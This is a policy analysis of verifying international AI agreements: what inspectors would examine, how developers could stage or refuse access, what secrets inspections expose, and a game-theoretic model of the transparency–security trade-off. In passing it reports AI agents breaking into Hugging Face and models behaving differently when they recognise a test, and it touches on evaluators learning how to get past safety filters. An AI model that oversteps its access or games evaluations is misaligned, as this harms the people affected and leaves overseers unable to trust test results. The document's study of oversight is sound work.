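# Inspecting AI projects: the conflict with secrecy and the risk of staged access

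## What an AI inspection would check and what access outsiders have now

In an AI inspection, outsiders examine an AI project to find out whether it keeps to agreed rules. Inspection is one part of verification, which means checking that a party honours an agreement and can also draw on satellite images, customs records or informants. The state or developer being examined is the inspected party, and the state or body examining it is the inspecting party (in technical papers, the "prover" and the "verifier"). As of late November 2026, no government has announced a treaty that both limits AI and provides for inspections. The evidence on how such inspections might work comes from treaties on other weapons, published designs, and the terms on which a few AI companies have begun to give outsiders access.

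Inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see how a developer builds its models and what it plans to do with them. A developer that fears this exposure can refuse access. One that is cheating can also stage the access by arranging a site, a model or a set of records so that inspectors mistake it for the real project, or for the whole project. How easily a developer can do either depends a good deal on what the inspectors need to examine, which varies with the rule they are checking.

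### The parts of a project

A developer trains a large AI model on tens of thousands of chips or more in a data centre. During a training run, the chips process data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the finished model responds. The developer's code sets the model's architecture and the procedure for adjusting the weights. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, tests some of them, and deploys one or more to customers or its own staff.

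*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes what inspectors could do at three kinds of site. At a data centre, they could match chip identifiers against a declared inventory, add up the site's computing power, look for tampering and read the records of large training runs. At a chip factory, they could estimate maximum output from the floor area and the number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They could also check half-finished chips from the production line for any monitoring circuitry the agreement requires. At the developer's offices, they could read code, compare the safeguards in place with those the developer promised, and interview staff.

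An inspector walking through a data hall can count racks but cannot tell what they are computing. Wasil and colleagues concede that data-centre visits would probably catch a forbidden training run only if the chips keep activity logs. Copies of a model's weights are even harder to track. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so an inspector who has found one copy knows very little about how many others exist.

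Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before public release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before release could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer may use a dangerous model internally long before release, and much of the risk depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal deployment. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

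### What a treaty might limit

One candidate is a cap on training compute, the example that the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* uses. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. The total for a run is

C = N × s × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, s the rated speed of each, u the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, and t the time. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a site has 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations per second (about the speed of Nvidia's H100), of which the developer gets 40 per cent. The site performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second and would need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or some 290 days, to reach the cap. With 100,000 chips it would need 29 days.

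Inspectors need a chip count to work out how much computing the site could have done. They also need usage logs, because the same chips could have been used for a month on one large training run, a hundred small ones or ordinary service to customers. In principle, inspectors don't have to read the code or access the model weights unless the agreement also restricts training data or algorithms, a possibility Wasil and colleagues mention.

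To enforce a ban on releasing untested models, inspectors have to test the model, or satisfy themselves that someone competent did, and then establish that the developer deployed the same weights that passed. Chip inventories hardly matter for this. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that the inspecting party may also have secrets to protect. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can train its model to pass, and a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge.

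Limits on military use look hardest to check. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Finding sarin is therefore enough to establish a violation, but an inspector who finds a cluster still has to ask what the deployed models do, who sends them requests and which systems act on the answers. A defence ministry would be especially reluctant to tell a foreigner any of this. Wasil and colleagues leave the detection of forbidden deployment to future research.

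### Genuine and complete

An inspector who has looked at a cluster, a log or a model still has to establish whether it is genuine (it is what the inspected party claims) and, separately, whether it is complete (nothing relevant is held elsewhere).

A developer subject to the cap of 10^26 FLOP might show an inspector the log of a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer forged the log or copied it from another machine, the evidence is not genuine. But the log could be authentic, and the developer could then have moved the checkpoint from that run to an undeclared site and trained it for another 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Every document the inspector sees would be true, but the model would have used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the cap. Wasil and colleagues list evasions of both kinds, such as doctoring logs and finishing the work in an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer.

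Checking that a declared site is what it seems and checking that there is no hidden site require mostly different measures. Reading more code and sampling more chips at a declared site makes it more likely that the site is what it seems, but reveals almost nothing about a second site. Satellite images might rule out a second large data centre, but they would not show what the known one computes. A few measures help with both checks. An engineer interviewed by inspectors may know about another site, and if inspectors have a reliable figure for how many chips the factories made, the chips they cannot match to a declared site put an upper bound on hidden capacity. A claim that some form of access "verifies" compliance should usually specify which of the two it establishes.

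Incompleteness does not require a secret building either. A developer can give inspectors the run of its real headquarters and leave out one team.

### Who does the inspecting

Arms control agreements have used three inspection arrangements. In party-on-party inspection, states inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In treaty-body inspection, the agreement creates its own inspectorate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In delegated inspection, the parties use an existing organisation, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded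 in 1957.

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of such arrangements, and several teams analysed it at a research sprint in April 2026. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues count 99 compliance mechanisms across 31 agreements in *Who Watches?* (Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 agreements for what appear to be the same 99 mechanisms). Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 are party-on-party. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, 53 per cent are party-on-party, 26 per cent are treaty-body and 21 per cent are delegated.

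If precedent held, a treaty between the United States and China would put American inspectors in Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors in American ones. That would be awkward for AI because both countries have frontier developers. The Lowy Institute piece warns that such inspectors could be lenient towards their own labs or use a visit to spy on a rival's methods. It proposes that Australia, which has no frontier models, contribute to a multilateral body, but acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral.

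The Uppsala figures are limited evidence. They record what negotiators wrote down, not whether the inspections worked, and because agreements average about three mechanisms each, a single elaborate treaty counts several times. Chennery and colleagues find that institutional bodies conduct 9 of the 13 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a place the inspecting party picks), although they account for only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. They infer that institutional credibility matters when relations are hostile. That is plausible, but thirteen cases could just as well reflect the drafting habits of a few conferences.

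An AI inspectorate would also have trouble hiring, because the companies it inspected would want to employ the same people who can recognise a doctored training log. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI.

### Access that the law compels

Harack wrote in April 2026 that developers generally gave evaluators only "black box" access, meaning they could put questions to a model and read its answers but could not see the training data, algorithms or weights. Since then a few outsiders have gained considerably more access, nearly all of them by invitation.

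The main exception is the European Union's AI Act. Under Articles 91 and 92, the European Commission may demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If these do not suffice, or if it is investigating systemic risks, the Commission may evaluate the model through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, which can include the source code. It may appoint independent experts to do this. Article 78 obliges officials and experts to protect trade secrets. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has held these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

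The European Commission is a foreign public authority to a developer in California or Hangzhou, so a binding right of foreign access does exist in a limited form. The AI Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission also may not freely share what it learns with other governments. The Act would therefore not help a state find out whether a rival's army was training a forbidden model.

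In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits of AI developers. State legislation can bind a company that operates in the state, but it doesn't give foreign inspectors access, and the US Constitution bars states from making treaties.

### Access by invitation

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI each pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same view of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged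 material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where investigations are narrow and publication needs Anthropic's approval.

The first large test of these terms came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers learn METR's conclusions and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, so anyone who wants to rely on the result, including a foreign government,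 has to trust METR.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", among them checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms differ from one assessor to the next. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supply the details:

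| Assessor | What it examines | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further assessment of monitoring is planned | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
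| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the pledge but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily.

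One claim Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Because the claim covers all internal use, a team that sees only selected models and records, even genuine ones, can refute it with one counterexample but cannot fully confirm it. The terms also allow Apollo to publish what employees say in interviews only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest.

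Time also limits what outsiders can check. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers.

Both companies worry about what information evaluators might take with them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes negotiations over having company staff watch embedded teams at work and over barring evaluators from serving at two labs at once. One contract that Reuters saw can stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The companies chose these nonprofits and contractors themselves, and they would very likely want at least as many precautions against inspectors from a rival power.

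Neither pledge has the force of law, though a signed contract binds its parties. The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which leading developers promised to engage independent outside auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see. OpenAI says its pilot supports its commitments under the accord.

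None of this gives a foreign state a right to enter. Allied governments do get some access, on terms the company has accepted. According to the Lowy Institute piece, Anthropic will carry out joint safety evaluations with Australia's AI Safety Institute under a memorandum, alongside the American, British and Japanese institutes.

The United States and China, the two rivals that matter most, have only talked so far. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they set up a dialogue on AI in September. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) commit the two governments to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected an exchange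 of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

After the summit, Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). To check that, inspectors from each country would have to study command procedures and software inside the other's armed forces, and Bessent mentioned no inspections. Trump told the same summit that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI and anything else that could control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

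## What an inspector would learn about algorithms, design and strategy

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers a deliberately demanding agreement under which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let outsiders monitor it. A monitor might ask for the chip inventory, the wiring between the chips, how busy they are, the traffic they exchange and details of the training job. Daley points out that the answers would also show how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading developer organises its most valuable industrial process.

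*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) names model weights and research ideas as the core sensitive information in AI. The research ideas include algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make a model cheaper to train or more capable. An inspector could also learn about system design (how a developer connects its chips and keeps them in use) and about strategy, such as which projects get the most computing power, when the next model is due and whether the armed forces are a customer. How much an inspector would learn depends on what they examine.

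### Chips, power and network traffic

The chip inventory that inspectors need to check a cap on training compute reveals strategic information but no algorithms. It shows the size of the national stock and, if inspectors return often enough, how quickly the country adds chips and replaces broken ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) advises states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspections do not expose that equipment too.

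Power data help inspectors find undeclared work at a declared site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose sensors that record power use, so that inspectors can check whether the declared jobs account for everything the site did. To interpret the readings, the inspecting party has to estimate how efficiently a given job should run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. That efficiency is itself a trade secret. It is the fraction u in the formula for a run's total computation, C = N × s × u × t, so an inspector who has the other four figures can solve for it:

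u = C / (N × s × t).

A run of 10^26 operations that takes 2.5 × 10^6 seconds (29 days) on 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, has a utilization u of 0.4. A rival whose clusters reach only 0.3 would learn from this figure that it could get a third more work out of the same hardware, but it would still have to find out how.

Network data would reveal more about the algorithms. Baker and colleagues describe taps, vetted by both sides, that would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared job. During training, chips constantly exchange intermediate results and computed adjustments to the weights. The traffic can also include kernels, the small programs that the chips run. Anyone with a full recording could work out how the developer divides a model among its chips, and perhaps much of the training method. Baker and colleagues therefore want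 the analysis to be confidential, but someone still has to design suitable taps or find existing ones.

### Logs, code and weights

Inspectors enforcing a compute cap need training logs, but a developer's ordinary logs usually hold much more than the cap requires, including the model's size, the amount of data and a curve showing how the model's error fell during training. A competitor could compare that curve with its own to see who gets more out of each unit of computation. It could also learn from failed runs which ideas it needn't try itself. Inspectors enforcing only a compute cap could manage with a log that omits most of this, provided they had another way to know that the log was genuine.

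Source code matters if the agreement restricts training methods or requires particular safeguards, but it exposes algorithmic secrets most directly. Evaluators already ask for it. According to Mother Jones, METR said in October that outsiders who experiment on unreleased models should ideally have the same code access as employees studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

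Inspectors may need access to the weights to check that the model in use is the one that passed its tests. They can compare two copies without studying the weights, but they may have to study them to test for hidden abilities. Anyone who obtains a full copy can run and modify the model without the developer's oversight, and can read the architecture from the dimensions of the weights.

An inspector could learn some of a model's architecture without seeing its weights. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators can work out a model's internal dimensions from its log-probabilities, the scores it assigns to each possible next word. They cite a 2024 attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that exploits the model's last layer, which produces these scores. If that layer turns an internal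 list of 10,000 numbers into scores for 100,000 words, the scores can vary in only about 10,000 independent ways, however many questions an evaluator asks. An evaluator who collects enough answers can count those ways and learn the length of the internal list, which is the model's width.

### Tests and interviews

Test results help enforce a ban on releasing dangerous or untested models, but they also reveal where a model is weak. Charnock and colleagues consider evaluators who can train a model further and examine its safety classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests. Such evaluators learn which tricks get past the filters, and an adversary could use that knowledge if it leaked. If a treaty required a test before every release, a rival on the inspecting side would also learn of each new model when the developer booked the test.

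Interviews can help check almost any rule, whereas technical tools often work only for narrow claims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends interviews, along with whistleblower programmes, partly because staff can tell inspectors whether a developer is keeping loosely worded safety commitments. Baker and colleagues add that inconsistencies between accounts may expose a violation, although this depends on how well the accomplices lie. But it is hard to limit what an interview reveals. A power meter records only power, while an engineer explaining why a run took nine weeks may well describe the technique that shortened it from twelve.

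A dispute that became public in October 2026 suggests that developers are nervous about such conversations. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company's stated reason was the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to Balesni, OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and he denies having shared any. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but it has not publicly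 specified what the three did wrong. The three warn that their dismissal has had a chilling effect on their former colleagues, whom an inspector would most want to interview.

### Why a method is harder to guard than a model

The weights, or parameters, of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes. Guards have to keep portable drives out of the building to stop a thief from carrying the weights out, but the developer can slow theft over the network by capping outgoing traffic. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to send the file, and a security team has a fair chance of noticing a transfer that runs at the cap for that long.

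A page of text takes up about 3,000 bytes and would leave over the same connection in three thousandths of a second, but anyone who has understood it can also carry the idea out in memory. If the page describes a method that halves the computation needed for training, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations becomes one of 2.5 × 10^26, and a site with 100,000 of the chips described above finishes it in 72 days instead of 145. Under a treaty that capped runs at 3 × 10^26 operations, the method would also make a forbidden model legal to train. Daley warns that, as algorithms improve, a run that complies with any compute threshold can produce the capability the threshold was meant to prevent.

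Halving the computation would be a large but plausible gain. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that algorithmic progress could be rapid and cites *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho's team estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that pace, one stolen page that halved the computation could be worth roughly 5 to 14 months of the whole field's progress. The estimate predates the current generation of models, and much of the progress came from published work that anyone could read.

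Developers know more about guarding weights than about guarding methods. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes giving people access to weights only if, and for as long as, they need it, with a dedicated team monitoring how each person uses that access. Many people still get access because many teams work on a large model. The same controls would be harder to apply to ideas, which researchers have to discuss with one another to do their work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says security for algorithmic secrets is likely more neglected than security for weights, and *AI Integrity* (2026) calls the field "significantly underdeveloped".

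The limited public record of thefts supports the same conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it also cites research suggesting that data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Methods, however, have been stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recounts the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including custom hardware designs and software for training advanced models. He took documents, which leave traces, and prosecutors might have had no case if he had instead memorised the most useful dozen pages.

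An inspector who has read a training method will still know it after leaving. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally pass on such knowledge. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. These may be adequate for a nonprofit employee who might later join a competitor, but they would do little about an inspector whose job is to report to a rival government.

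### What compliance data reveal in combination

A treaty might avoid most of these exposures by requiring only a short signed statement about how the chips were used, rather than code or weights. Daley argues that even this statement could reveal a good deal once the inspecting party combines it with other sources.

Suppose a developer confirms each week whether a training run above the threshold is under way. After two years, the inspecting party knows when every large run began and ended, and it can compare those dates with public release dates. If the last three models came out about four months after their runs finished, it can roughly predict when the next will appear. Inspectors can also combine the answers to repeated questions. If they may ask whether a site used more than a certain amount of computation last month, and may choose the amount each time, ten yes-or-no answers narrow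 the figure to about a thousandth of the original range.

Daley lists power consumption, satellite images, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements as sources that a rival could combine with the compliance data. Patterns in chip outages might show how reliable a country's computing base is. The inspecting party can also keep the data, so the inspected party has to consider what better analytical tools will extract from it years later. He expects this fear to grow in a cycle, in which a worried state provides less data, its rival becomes less sure of compliance and demands more access, and the first state worries more.

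His answer is a requirement he calls filterability, which means the monitoring system must make the compliance signal technically and institutionally separable from the secret. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they don't need would not be enough. A technical body would have to specify which adversaries it is defending against and what each monitoring method can reveal beyond the compliance claim. It would then test how much leaks when someone repeats queries or combines the answers with outside data, and limit how long anyone keeps the records. The inspected party would receive auditable evidence of what the monitors collected, retained and disclosed.

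Daley himself says it is still conjecture that anyone can build this for frontier computing against a hostile state. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, which are much narrower than verifying a whole treaty. The treaty's safeguards also can't stop an intelligence agency from combining official reports with what it has gathered elsewhere.

Harack is more hopeful in Lawfare. With privacy-preserving computation, one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right code ran on the right data. If this works at scale, it protects the data used in the check. Daley is also concerned about what the results reveal, and the inspecting party has to see those for the check to be useful. The two positions are compatible, but they imply different priorities. If privacy-preserving computation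 removes most of the exposure, the remaining work is largely engineering. But if a series of correct and minimal answers still reveals a rival's schedule, negotiators will also have to limit how often inspectors may ask and how precise the answers are, which would make detection somewhat harder.

### How deep an audit has to go

An inspected party has to expose as much as a reliable check requires, and developers and auditors have argued for years about how much that is. Companies' reasons for limiting access include trade secrets and private or sensitive information, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Charnock and colleagues add the staff time that supervision takes and the risk that a long evaluation will delay a release. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property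 can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, so a lab can't always withhold its secrets and hand over the rest.

Stephen Casper and colleagues set out the opposing case in 2024. They argued that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues, with Casper among them, have since proposed three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
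|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also some internals, such as log-probabilities or activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while answering) | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, including the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive |

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability and, with enough time, less likely to report one that isn't there. Evaluators have often had little time. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues believe that companies can contain most of the security risk by letting evaluators use some white-box tools through an interface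 that doesn't give them the weights. Companies would also borrow precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity records and escorted reading rooms. Those precautions seem reasonable for a contractor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement and can be sued, but they offer weaker protection against an auditor who works for a rival state.

Goyal and colleagues tested how far access actually helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was (their measure of computing power). They gave these auditors three tasks:

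- **Fairness:** estimate how differently a model treats two groups, across 1,650 small classifiers that the researchers trained.
- **Manipulation:** decide whether the developer reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input, across 1,500 small classifiers.
- **Lies:** decide whether a reply is a lie, using four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

For fairness, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. For lies, the first hidden layer of access was crucial, and access beyond it added little. On kinds of lie the auditors had not trained on, a larger auditor helped, but more access did not always help. For manipulation, access was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most, probably because they retain the clearest trace of which input the model actually received.

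The manipulation task is the closest of the three to a treaty inspection, because the auditor has to consider that the developer may be cheating. The results suggest that an inspecting party could accept shallow access for some questions and ask for more queries or computing power instead, but would lose a lot by doing so when it suspects substitution. However, the evidence comes from small classifiers and one specific trick, and a state that could fabricate a consistent set of internal readings would be harder to catch. The results also depend on the auditors the researchers built, and a better method might need less access.

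### What secrecy can hide

Some secrecy makes people safer. *AI Integrity* describes the filters that developers use to keep maliciously altered data out of training, and notes that attackers find it harder to get past a filter if they don't know how it works. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in the Financial Express, accepts that publishing a powerful model's exact weaknesses could do serious damage, but distinguishes protecting technical details from sparing a company embarrassment. A developer can cite safety in both cases, and outsiders can't check that claim without seeing what the developer withheld.

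Secrecy sometimes hides poor security. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports that in June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their protective measures. They added that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. If a developer guards its weights poorly, confidentiality keeps governments and customers from finding out, but a capable intruder may still discover it.

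The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to tell whether a record is missing or has been withheld to protect a secret. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. That account does not show that OpenAI withheld the transcripts deliberately, and the researchers praised the access they eventually received. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

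Secrecy has also concealed violations. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under the convention until defectors exposed the programme. It also recounts that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because of concerns about proprietary information. The lack of inspections therefore protected both American companies' legitimate secrets and a Soviet weapons programme.

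A treaty could make secrecy less useful to a cheating state by treating a refusal to cooperate as itself a breach, or by presuming that it indicates a violation, which Baker and colleagues say is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation. An honest state with real secrets would also lose its right to refuse, so it would probably accept such a clause only if inspections revealed little beyond whether it was complying.

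## Why access that proves compliance can weaken the party that grants it

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) work out mathematically how much an inspection can reveal before a deal becomes impossible. Arms races are expensive, so both sides should prefer an agreement that leaves them in the same relative position for less money, yet they rarely sign one. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting the rival look anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because the rival would also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

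### The model

State A inspects, and state B might arm. They bargain over disputed issues worth 1 in each period. In every period, A either takes some costly action against B (an invasion, sanctions or its own arms build-up, all of which count as conflict) or offers B a share. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and, if it accepts, whether to try to arm. If the attempt succeeds, everyone sees that B is stronger. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt.

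| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now | 0.9 |
| T | Value of the whole dispute over time, 1/(1 − δ) | 10 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of one attempt | 0.05 |
| A₀, B₀ | What A and B get without a deal, while B is closed | 8 and 1 |
| Bₙ | What B gets once it is newly armed | 9 |
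| Aₘ, Bₘ | What A and B get from conflict while B is open to monitoring | Depends on what leaks |
| τ | Chance that A detects a failed attempt | To be found |

Without a deal, B tries to arm. With these numbers, A prefers conflict to waiting, because peace would have to give A at least 8 and B at least 4, the expected value of its attempts to arm. That requires at least 12, but only about 9.7 is left after what B's attempts use up. A₀ and B₀ are therefore what each side gets from conflict here. They add up to 9, so conflict destroys 1.

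In a deal, B refrains from arming and A offers it more than it would otherwise get. The deal is closed if A relies on its own spies and satellites, and open if B also admits inspectors or hands over information. An open deal can hold if and only if it satisfies two inequalities. The first ensures that B will not cheat secretly while the inspectors are there:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(Bₙ − Bₚ) − k.

Here Aₚ and Bₚ are what the two states get when A punishes B for cheating, and S = T − Aₚ − Bₚ is the surplus from keeping the deal. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, which is the surplus multiplied by the chance that the attempt is detected. The right side is B's temptation, which is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. A closed deal only has to satisfy this inequality, with the lower τ that A can achieve on its own.

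B can also cheat openly, by expelling the inspectors and then arming. A has a way out too, which is to start a conflict while it still has the advantage of access. The second inequality requires the deal to be worth enough to cover both options:

1 + δAₘ − k + δ[λBₙ + (1 − λ)B₀] ≤ T.

Aₘ grows as inspectors learn more that is useful in a conflict. If it grows too much, A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. So a deal needs enough openness to deter B, but not so much that it tempts A. If the openness needed to deter B is already enough to tempt A, no open deal exists.

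### A worked case

Suppose first that monitoring leaks nothing. Punishment then leaves the states with 8 and 1, and S is 1. The first inequality becomes

0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ 0.9 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.05 = 0.67,

which gives τ ≥ 0.716. A has to catch at least 72 per cent of failed attempts. If its satellites and spies can do that already, it doesn't need inspectors. The second inequality becomes

1 + 0.9Aₘ − 0.05 + 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.9) ≤ 10,

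which gives Aₘ ≤ 8.256. Conflict was worth 8 to A before it had any access, so a leak that improved A's prospects by little more than 3 per cent would rule out a deal. The figures are only illustrative, and a costlier conflict would leave more room.

To see how leakage closes the range, suppose that A can detect 30 per cent of attempts without help, and that every further ten percentage points of detection transfer a fixed amount of conflict value from B to A:

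| Value transferred per ten points | λ | Detection needed to deter B | Detection above which A would exploit its access | Open deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.72 | No limit | Yes |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.94 | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.62 | No |
| 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.54 | No |

Doubling the leak rules out a deal mainly by lowering the maximum. Faster arming both raises the minimum and lowers the maximum, because B has more to gain from a secret attempt and from expelling the inspectors and racing.

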